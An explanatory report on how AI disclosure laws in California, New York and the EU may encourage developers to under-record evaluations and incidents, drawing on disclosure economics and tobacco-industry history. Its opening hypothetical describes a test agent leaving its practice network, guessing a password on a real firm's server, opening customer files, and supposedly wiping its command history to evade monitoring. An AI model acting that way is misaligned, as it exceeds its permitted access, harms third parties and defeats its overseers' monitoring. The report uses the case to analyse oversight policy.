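# Incentives to under-record AI evaluations and incidents, and how audits can detect missing records

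## What is under-recording, and which duties on AI developers could encourage it?

Under-recording means collecting, writing down, classifying or keeping less evidence than an organisation could and should, whatever the motive. It happens in hospitals, factories and banks. It also happens among developers of advanced AI models, where it affects evaluations (planned tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave) and records of incidents (cases in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised). Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that require developers to share part of this evidence with governments or the public. A company that tests less, writes less down or deletes records sooner has less to share, and under the wording of some provisions it breaks no rule by doing so.

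Whether a duty encourages under-recording therefore depends heavily on how it is drafted, especially on whether it begins when a company happens to learn something or requires the company to investigate.

### Five points at which a record can be lost

Take an invented case. A developer is testing an unreleased model as an agent, which means that the model works through a task by itself, running commands and using tools. The task is to break into a practice network that engineers built for the purpose. Someone has left a firewall rule open. At three in the morning the agent follows a route out of the practice network, reaches the server of a real logistics firm, guesses a password, opens some customer files, does not find the file it was sent for, and returns. The test ends an hour later with a pass mark. Nobody comes to harm, and the logistics firm notices nothing. (Several developers disclosed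 real events of broadly this kind in 2026.)

A regulator can hear of that night only if somebody at the company looks at what happened. The testing software returns a passing score. The event goes unseen unless a person reads the transcript (the stored record of one model run, including its inputs, outputs, tool use and any visible reasoning) or a monitoring program checks the network traffic for unexpected addresses. A developer may run thousands of tests in a night, too many for any staff to read, so not looking is the default even when nobody has any ill will.

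Suppose an engineer does look and spots the strange address. She can open an incident ticket and attach the transcript. Or she can just tell a colleague, close the firewall rule and restart the run, in which case only two people at the company know about it and neither has written it down.

If an employee writes a ticket, someone then has to classify it. "Misconfigured test environment" and "unauthorised access to another company's system" can both be true descriptions of the same event, but the company's lawyers will probably see the ticket only if it has the second title. Legal definitions matter most at this step, because a company sorts events by the legal threshold and keeps those below it internal.

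The developer also has to keep the record. Transcripts take up storage, and this one contains a third party's customer data, which the developer has legitimate privacy reasons to erase. Many systems also delete old logs on a schedule. If the developer keeps logs for only thirty days and the logistics firm discovers a leak four months later, nobody will be able to connect the leak with the test.

The last step is for the company to send the report. If it fails to do so, the evidence still exists, unlike with the other four failures, and an inspector, a court order or a disgruntled employee can bring it out. Very little evidence exists when nobody looked for a problem or nobody wrote anything down.

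A missing record does not show whether the cause was deliberate avoidance, lack of capacity, poor tools or honest error. The engineer who never opened the transcript may have been told not to, or she may have been one of two people covering ten thousand runs. The logging tool may have dropped the network data, or she may have read the address and assumed it belonged to the practice network. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a written instruction or a change of policy shortly after a new law. Legal texts can show that a rule leaves room for avoidance, but not that anyone has taken advantage of it.

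### Disclosure, collection and retention

Three kinds of duty are relevant here. A disclosure duty requires an organisation to share what it knows or holds with a regulator, a court or the public. A collection duty requires it to run a test, watch for an event or create a record. A retention duty requires it to keep a record unaltered for a set time.

Two hypothetical developers operate under a law that contains only a disclosure duty, and agents from both break into the logistics firm. Developer A monitors its network traffic and stores every transcript, so it finds the intrusion and reports it. It then spends weeks answering the regulator's questions and is covered in the press. Developer B does no monitoring and deletes its transcripts every Friday. It files no report but still complies with the law, because it never knew about the intrusion. The burden of the law falls entirely on A,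 although B is the more dangerous company.

Adding only a retention duty does little, because B has no records to keep. Adding only a collection duty would force B to monitor and log, but B could still delete the logs afterwards. With all three duties in place, B is in breach from the first day it fails to monitor, even if no agent has ever escaped. A regulator can then see that B has no monitoring system and act on that, without having to prove an intrusion that left no trace.

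The incentive to under-record is one of several that developers face. They also want to find faults in their own products, and a company that did no testing would have trouble selling to a bank. Some duties to collect information are also of little use. For example, an outsider would find it hard to prove that a developer had breached a duty to test "appropriately".

When a reporting deadline starts also depends on the statute's wording, which may be "discovers", "becomes aware", "determines" or "has a reasonable belief". "Has a reasonable belief" is the most demanding, because it can bind a company that had the facts but never drew the conclusion. That covers a case where an engineer saw the evidence and misclassified it, but not one where nobody opened the transcript.

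### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The incident rule covers both groups, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

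That incident rule is almost purely a disclosure duty. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of that discovery. The Act's only requirement about how to discover incidents is that a large developer describe, in a safety framework it writes itself, how it approaches "identifying and responding to" them.

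The definition of a critical safety incident has four branches:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

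The bar for "catastrophic risk" is high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

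The break-in at the logistics firm meets none of the four. The agent stole no weights, injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage. Suppose it had also wiped its command history so that the developer's monitor would miss the break-in. That looks like a deceptive technique, and the exemption for evaluations would probably not apply, because the evaluation was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The outcome would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgement first.

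The exemption for evaluations removes one reason to avoid testing. If every lie a model told in a deception test were a reportable incident, the developer that ran the most deception tests would file the most reports and look the worst. But the exemption also means that the state and the public learn the results of such tests only through the summaries developers publish, so what they learn depends on what each developer chose to test and how much it included.

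Separate provisions cover those summaries. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, along with their results, when it releases a new model. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation, so a developer that has promised a test must run it, which is a kind of collection duty. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can promise less the next year if it posts the new framework with a justification within 30 days. A company that tested nothing would struggle to describe its approach at all, so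 the room for under-recording lies in how many tests it runs, how deep they go and how often it repeats them.

The wording is looser still for models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Its framework must also address internal use, so reporting nothing at all would be hard to justify. But the duty to send summaries covers only assessments that exist, so a developer that makes one assessment a year has less to report than one that makes ten.

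The Act requires developers to keep few records. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, must keep the unredacted information for five years, but there is no general duty to keep test results, transcripts or logs. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer with many bad results cannot in good faith write that it knows of no serious problem, but one that never ran the tests may be able to, though a court could well ask whether its ignorance was reasonable.

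Penalties under SB 53 run up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a fair reading of the text. Whistleblowers can help when records are missing, since an employee can report what she saw even if nobody wrote it down. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations or serious dangers, and it requires large developers to run an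 anonymous internal channel for them. The state's general whistleblower protections still apply to everyone else.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's thresholds and all four branches of its incident definition, with the same exemption for evaluations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

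New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which counted the 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident had occurred. Under that wording, a developer could delay the deadline by putting off the determination. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), adds an alternative trigger, which is learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An engineer who has read the transcript can therefore no longer delay the deadline by leaving the ticket unlabelled. A court might read California's "discovering" in much the same way, but New York's text makes the rule explicit. The New York deadline still doesn't start until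 the developer learns the facts.

An earlier version of New York's bill, numbered 6953-A on the State Senate's site, would have imposed stronger duties. Large developers would have had to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. They would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill also defined safety incidents more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

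New York's amended RAISE Act contains no duty to record tests. The policy-tracking firm MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the amendments also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections. The transparency section, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) and checked in October 2026, has the same five-year retention rule for redacted material as California's law, and no broader one. Compared with the earlier version of the bill, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

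New York gives the state more control than California does in two respects. First, a large developer needs approval from the supervising office, a new unit in the Department of Financial Services, to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California it only has to give written notice. Second, the New York office can make rules, and it may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements", including information gathered after an incident. It is doubtful that this power extends to requiring developers to keep logs, because the statute's examples all concern passing information on. Both states may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. Congress has passed none, though members have proposed several bills.

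### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies faces, and for the general-purpose models that many products run on. For high-risk systems, the Act contains all three kinds of duty, and the collection duty is unusually specific. Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system presents a risk, support monitoring after sale, and let users oversee the system's operation. For remote biometric identification systems, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Automatic logging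 removes one of the five points of loss, because nobody has to decide whether an event is worth writing down.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep any of these logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor it and inform the provider of any serious incident. Article 72 requires providers to monitor the system after sale, based on a written plan. The Commission must issue guidance on that plan by September 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026.

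Article 73 requires providers to report a "serious incident", which is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is a far lower bar than the American one, since a single injured person can be enough. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 73*, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the provider does not answer a deployer within 24 hours, the reporting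 duty passes to the deployer. This gives a second organisation, with its own logs, a reason to report the incident.

A provider's duty to investigate begins only after "the reporting of a serious incident". The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis. A provider that never becomes aware of an incident therefore doesn't have to carry out the investigation required of one that reports.

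The Digital Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 but delayed when some of them apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, it postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging and log-keeping articles. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 73 is in another chapter and applies from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The duty to report therefore formally took effect sixteen months to two years before the duty to log. This gap may matter less in practice, because the provisions that define a high-risk system were also postponed. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those provisions apply.

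The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole responsibility for most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind are reported to the AI Office, which can demand information and inspect premises. It can fine a company for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal demand, but a truthful answer that the company holds no such record would not count as any of these.

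None of the high-risk rules would apply to the hypothetical break-in, because the model was not yet on the market and was not being put to a high-risk use.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The rules most relevant to large AI developers are in Chapter V of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, about 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

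Article 55, which the Omnibus did not amend, covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. Unlike the incident rules in California and New York, Article 55 imposes a statutory duty to create evidence, and that duty does not depend on what the developer has put in its own framework. However, the article does not specify how much testing is enough or how long anyone must keep the results.

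The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta declined. Under that chapter, signatories commit to run state-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk they identify, including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and to keep monitoring the model after release. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. A developer that deletes its transcripts as it goes would struggle to provide these samples.

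The chapter goes some way towards requiring signatories to look for incidents. They are to search outside sources such as police reports, media coverage and research papers for signs that their model was involved in harm, and make it easy for users and other third parties to report. Initial reports are due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They keep incident documentation for at least five years, and documentation of the model and its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

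The deadlines still run from awareness that the model was involved. The long retention period applies to a description of the evaluations and their results, which is much less than every transcript. The developer also has considerable say over what counts as state of the art in a field where methods change every few months.

Of these instruments, the code comes closest to covering what the agent did at the logistics firm, because it lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category and does not require deaths. Guessing a password and opening some files may not amount to a "serious" breach, though. The Act may also not apply, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay in a practice network but ended up on a real firm's server does not fit clearly into either category.

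The table sorts the provisions by what triggers them. Duties in the second column apply only once a developer knows or holds certain information, while those in the third apply even if it knows nothing.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Triggered by knowledge or existing records alone | Requires evidence to be created | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Incident reports, 15 days or 24 hours from discovery; summaries of "any assessment" of internal use | Only the tests that a large developer promises in its own framework | Five years, for redacted material only |
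| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Incident reports, 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief, 24 hours if life is at risk; summaries of "any assessment" of internal use | Only the tests that a large developer promises in its own framework | Five years, for redacted material only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (reporting from August 2026; logging from December 2027 or August 2028) | Incident reports, 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness; investigation after a report | Automatic logs (Article 12); monitoring by providers and deployers (Articles 72 and 26) | At least six months for logs (Articles 19 and 26) |
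| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force; fines since August 2026) | Incident reports without undue delay | Evaluations, documented adversarial testing, tracking of incidents (Article 55) | No period in Article 55 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Incident reports, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | State-of-the-art and open-ended evaluations, model reports with samples, searches for incidents, monitoring after release | Five years for incidents; ten years for evaluation documentation |

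## When does a duty to disclose make it rational not to find out?

The hypothetical Developer B, which does no monitoring and so has nothing to report, benefits from its ignorance only if others, such as customers and investors, don't hold its silence against it. They may do so if they notice that Developer A publishes results and B doesn't. Economists have studied this situation since about 1980, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods. They first found that a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Later work found conditions under which it does gain, and under which a legal duty to disclose gives it a reason not to test.

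### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a seller who gives no number has an empty box.

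The same reasoning works from the top down. A seller with 100 apples discloses the number so that buyers will not assume the box is average. The seller with 99 then has the best undisclosed box and discloses the number too, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

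If unravelling worked for AI, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary, because customers would assume that a developer that published no result for a bioweapons test had a model that failed it. Unravelling requires that the seller knows the quality of the goods, that anyone can easily check a disclosure and, according to Milgrom, that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. Real markets often don't meet these conditions. According to the literature review in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), makers of healthy food volunteer nutritional information, makers of unhealthy food often do not, and compulsory labels then shift demand. Shoppers had evidently not been assuming the worst about unlabelled food.

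Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would do their firms no commercial harm if released. One of his answers was that a manager sometimes has no forecast and cannot prove that he has none. Suppose that half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely. When a seller gives no number, a buyer can no longer assume that the box is empty. The seller may not have counted, in which case the box holds 50 apples on average, or may have counted and found few. In equilibrium, the boxes sold without a number hold about 41 apples on average, and buyers pay for that many. Sellers who have counted more than 41 give the number, and those who have counted fewer keep quiet and get the price of 41 apples.

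Sellers can hide bad boxes by staying silent even when few boxes are uncounted. If 90 per cent of sellers have counted, the cut-off falls to 24 apples, and if 99 per cent have, it is still about nine. Because a few sellers really do not know their count, buyers cannot tell which of the silent sellers have very bad boxes. Outsiders have a similar difficulty with AI developers, because a developer might have run any of hundreds of tests on a model and there is no public list of the ones it did run.

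### How a duty can make ignorance believable

In Dye's model, ignorance is random. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let the seller decide whether to test. They find that a seller will choose not to test only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they describe as paradoxical.

Testing is free in their model. Without a duty to disclose, buyers know that any seller could have tested and hidden a bad result, so they assume that a silent seller did exactly that. Saying "we never tested" does not help, since a seller with a bad result would say the same. The seller can avoid this assumption only by testing and publishing the result. If sellers have a duty to disclose and obey it, buyers can infer that a silent seller did not test. They then treat the product as average, which makes not testing a tolerable choice. California's duty to submit summaries of internal-use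 assessments could have this effect, because it gives the state some reason to believe a developer that reports having made none.

Real tests cost money, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product causes. To illustrate with invented numbers that are consistent with the paper's equations, suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The firm earns 25 if buyers know the product is harmless, 9 if they know it is dangerous, and 16 if they know only the average risk.

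Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 half the time and 9 half the time, an average of 17. A firm that does not test earns 16, so it will pay up to 1 for a test. The test has value even though the firm must publish bad results, because knowing the truth lets it set a better price.

The test is worth much more under voluntary disclosure. If half of all firms test, the silent firms are a mixture of untested ones and ones that found a danger, so buyers expect more harm than average from them and a silent firm earns about 13.4. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 25 instead, and if the result is bad it can stay silent and still earn 13.4, so the test is worth about 5.8. A duty to disclose cuts that to 1, partly because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and partly because buyers stop suspecting untested firms of hiding danger.

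Less testing is sometimes better for society. With the same numbers, the information is worth 2 to society. The duty makes firms skip worthwhile tests that cost between 1 and 2, but without it they pay for wasteful tests that cost between 2 and 5.8, and conceal the bad results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information-gathering and that a duty is desirable for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, but found no appealing general condition for when. Their measure of welfare counts only the firms and their customers, though. Many of the harms that AI evaluations test for, such as a cyberattack on a third party, would fall on people who never bought the product, so the loss to society from a skipped test is probably larger than these models imply.

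Shavell's favourable view of mandatory disclosure also depends on the seller and the buyer starting out with the same beliefs. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) considers a woman who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but she would have to show the report to any buyer. If the survey's main use would be to guide repairs, owners with strong suspicions do not commission one, because they prefer buyers to mistake them for owners of sound houses. Owners of sound houses do commission surveys, to distinguish themselves from those owners, although they have little to find. The total number of surveys may therefore be high even though the worst houses go unexamined. AI staff often have a hunch about a model from informal use before anyone plans a formal evaluation, so this version of the theory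 seems closer to their position than Shavell's.

### Monitoring that creates evidence

Developers also have to decide how closely to watch their systems for incidents. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed a similar decision for firms that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of those that still occur, because the firm now has evidence of them.

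Suppose that employees commit ten crimes a year, the authorities discover two, and the fine is 1 per crime. The firm pays 2. With monitoring, employees commit only six, but the authorities use the firm's own records to discover half of them. The firm then pays 3, so its fines rise even though it has prevented four crimes. The incentive reverses if the monitoring works very well. If only three crimes remained, the firm would expect to pay 1.5, less than it pays without monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared strict liability of this kind with rules that reduce a firm's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. A later section covers these rules along with other legal remedies.

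A monitor that detects an AI agent leaving its practice network helps the developer's engineers prevent the next escape, but it also starts the deadline for reporting this one. Under Arlen's argument, the developer has a reason to avoid the monitor only if having to report escapes would hurt it more than preventing them would help.

### A worked example

An example with a single test shows how large that cost has to be. The test costs 1, and there is a 0.2 probability that the model has a serious flaw. Finding the flaw saves the developer 10, for example by avoiding a recall. The expected saving is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the test has a net value of 2 − 1 = 1 and the developer runs it.

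Now suppose a law requires the developer to disclose any flaw it finds, and disclosure costs it 8 in bad press, lost sales and staff time. The test is worth 0.2 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −0.6, so the developer does not run it. A manager with a limited budget would reach the same decision by ranking projects by return, without trying to hide anything.

If the cost of disclosure is halved to 4, the value of testing becomes 0.2 × (10 − 4) − 1 = +0.2, so the developer runs the test. The break-even cost is 5, so a disclosure duty can impose considerable costs on a developer without changing what the developer tests. Most of the argument about any particular law is over whether its costs exceed the break-even point.

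The other remedy is to penalize developers for not testing. A developer will prefer the real test to no test if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds 0.6, so if the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 6. But a developer could also avoid the fine by running a token test that never finds anything. If the token test costs 0.1, its payoff is −0.1, compared with −0.6 for the real test. A duty to test therefore gets the developer to run the real test only if the regulator can tell the two apart.

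Safety rules can require only narrow tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that American mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test for longer or check whether the smoke was toxic. Sellers who design their own tests may also prefer uninformative ones. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz argue in *Test Design* (2019) that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

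The developer's calculation leaves out harm to other people. If an undiscovered flaw would also cause 30 in damage to outsiders, the test is worth 0.2 × (10 + 30) − 1 = +7 to the developer and outsiders combined. The developer still skips the test to avoid its own expected loss of 0.6.

The same gap can appear without any disclosure law. If qualified testers are scarce and the test costs 2.5, its net value is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the developer skips it for lack of capacity. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether testing changes when the cost of disclosure changes but the cost of testing does not.

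### What could weaken the incentive

The saving of 10 matters most because it measures how much the developer needs the result for its own purposes. If the saving were 20, the test would be worth 0.2 × (20 − 8) − 1 = +1.4, even with the full disclosure cost. A developer has to know whether its agent finishes customers' tasks, so a reporting rule is unlikely to stop it from finding out. The incentive to stay ignorant should be strongest for risks that fall mainly on other people. Liability can move those risks back to the developer. Polinsky and Shavell show that if firms must compensate customers for all harm, whatever care they took, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same amount of testing, because customers no longer mind the risk and the firm wants to know its own costs. This requires victims to trace the harm to the firm, which the firm Arlen describes can make harder by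 keeping no evidence.

Outsiders can also discover flaws. Suppose they would find half of all serious flaws anyway, and the developer would then pay the same 8. An untested flaw already has an expected disclosure cost of 4, so testing adds only 4 more, and the value of the test returns to +0.2. This is one reason outside researchers and victims who keep their own logs matter even if they never see the developer's records. But testing would again add more to the expected cost if a court would treat a company more harshly for having known about a flaw.

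Employees can have a similar effect. The engineers who proposed the test know that the company turned it down. If there is a one in ten chance that one of them tells a journalist or a regulator, and the scandal would cost the company 10, then not testing has an expected cost of 1 and the company is better off running the test. The law can raise that chance. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm knows nothing, but that the state can at least sometimes establish what a firm knows, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Their whole analysis of mandatory disclosure depends on this assumption, which is a strong one when nobody ran the test, because the only thing to discover may be a conversation.

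It is harder to tell whether concern for reputation encourages or discourages testing. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again "to create the strongest case for nondisclosure". A developer that sells to the same banks every year has more to lose from a concealed flaw. But much of the loss of 8 from disclosure is itself damage to reputation. Customers who compare companies by their number of reported incidents would penalise thorough testing, while those who ask how the testing was done would reward it.

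Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find that a firm may test less if outsiders can see whether it has tested. In their model, disclosure is voluntary, and the firm must pay both to gather evidence and to have it certified. The firm cares only about how highly outsiders rate it. Good and bad results cancel out on average, so it expects testing to bring a cost but no gain in its rating. If outsiders can see that it has gathered no evidence, they have no reason to suspect that it is hiding any, so it can skip testing without hurting its rating. If they cannot see this, the firm is tempted to test in secret and certify the result if it is good. Outsiders therefore end up better informed when they cannot see whether the firm has tested, provided that testing and certification are cheap enough. *Private Experimentation* and similar work have found related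 effects, and *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a model by Henry in which a researcher whose work is hidden does extra research to counter the suspicion of selective reporting.

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, nobody can punish a firm for not testing. A regulator with that power needs to see which tests took place, so visibility helps. A public register of evaluations is riskier if developers have no duty to test, because an empty entry would confirm a developer's ignorance without leading to any penalty.

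Heavier penalties for withholding can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) considers a seller who must compensate the buyer if someone later discovers that the seller hid bad news. Raising the damages makes the seller disclose less often over a wide range of cases. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset about which the seller has said nothing, so more sellers keep quiet. The result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. It also requires that the damages go to the buyer, so it does not carry over directly to fines paid to a state, like those in California and New York.

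### When silence costs too much

When the penalty for silence is high and a report costs little, firms can report too much. Banks must monitor their customers' transactions and tell the authorities about any that look like money laundering, and they face fines if they miss one. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are not very suspicious, so more reports can carry less information.

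Suppose a report costs a bank $50 of staff time and the authorities always find out about laundering it failed to report. If the fine is $1,000, the bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being criminal. If the fine is $100,000, it should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance. Investigators then have to find the same few criminals among many more reports.

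American banks and other institutions filed about 840,000 suspicious activity reports in 2014 and over 1.1 million in 2019, according to official data cited by Gao et al. (2022). Defensive reporting could explain this increase, but better monitoring or more crime could explain it equally well, so evidence on the quality of reports is more useful. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that the number of reports rose and their quality fell in most of the countries it compared. In the Netherlands the number fell and quality improved, which the paper attributes partly to differences in legal institutions and culture. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports that Italian banks filed before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more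 reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from a supervisor can therefore produce useful reports as well as poor ones.

Banks and AI developers face different incentives. A suspicious activity report is mainly bad news for the bank's customer, while an incident report is bad news for the developer that files it. A bank also cannot easily avoid having the evidence, because it must record transactions to run accounts, whereas a developer can run an agent without keeping a transcript. California's high threshold for incidents and low maximum fine give its largest developers little reason to over-report. The European Union's larger fines and lower thresholds make defensive reporting more plausible there. Even so, a company could report every minor anomaly that its existing monitors flag and still decline to build a new monitor, because the fine for not reporting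 applies to what it has already seen.

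## Have companies avoided studying their own products to limit what they might have to disclose?

A company that decides against a study rarely writes down why. Most of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from lawsuits in which courts made companies hand over internal letters and emails. Many of these documents come from cigarette makers and Meta. For toxic chemicals, and for lead and radon in homes, the evidence is mainly that tests are missing and that the rules give owners or manufacturers little reason to run them.

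### Tobacco

In January 1954, the American cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research into smoking and health, and they set up a joint body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund it. But in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a civil racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological research on smoking in their own American laboratories, particularly experiments on live animals.

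The companies did not fully keep the agreement. Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, wrote in 1968 that some rivals seemed to be expanding their biological work, and he wanted his own company to do the same. R.J. Reynolds had scientists exposing animals to smoke at a laboratory in Winston-Salem. In 1970, after company lawyers had collected the staff's notebooks, it closed the laboratory and dismissed the staff.

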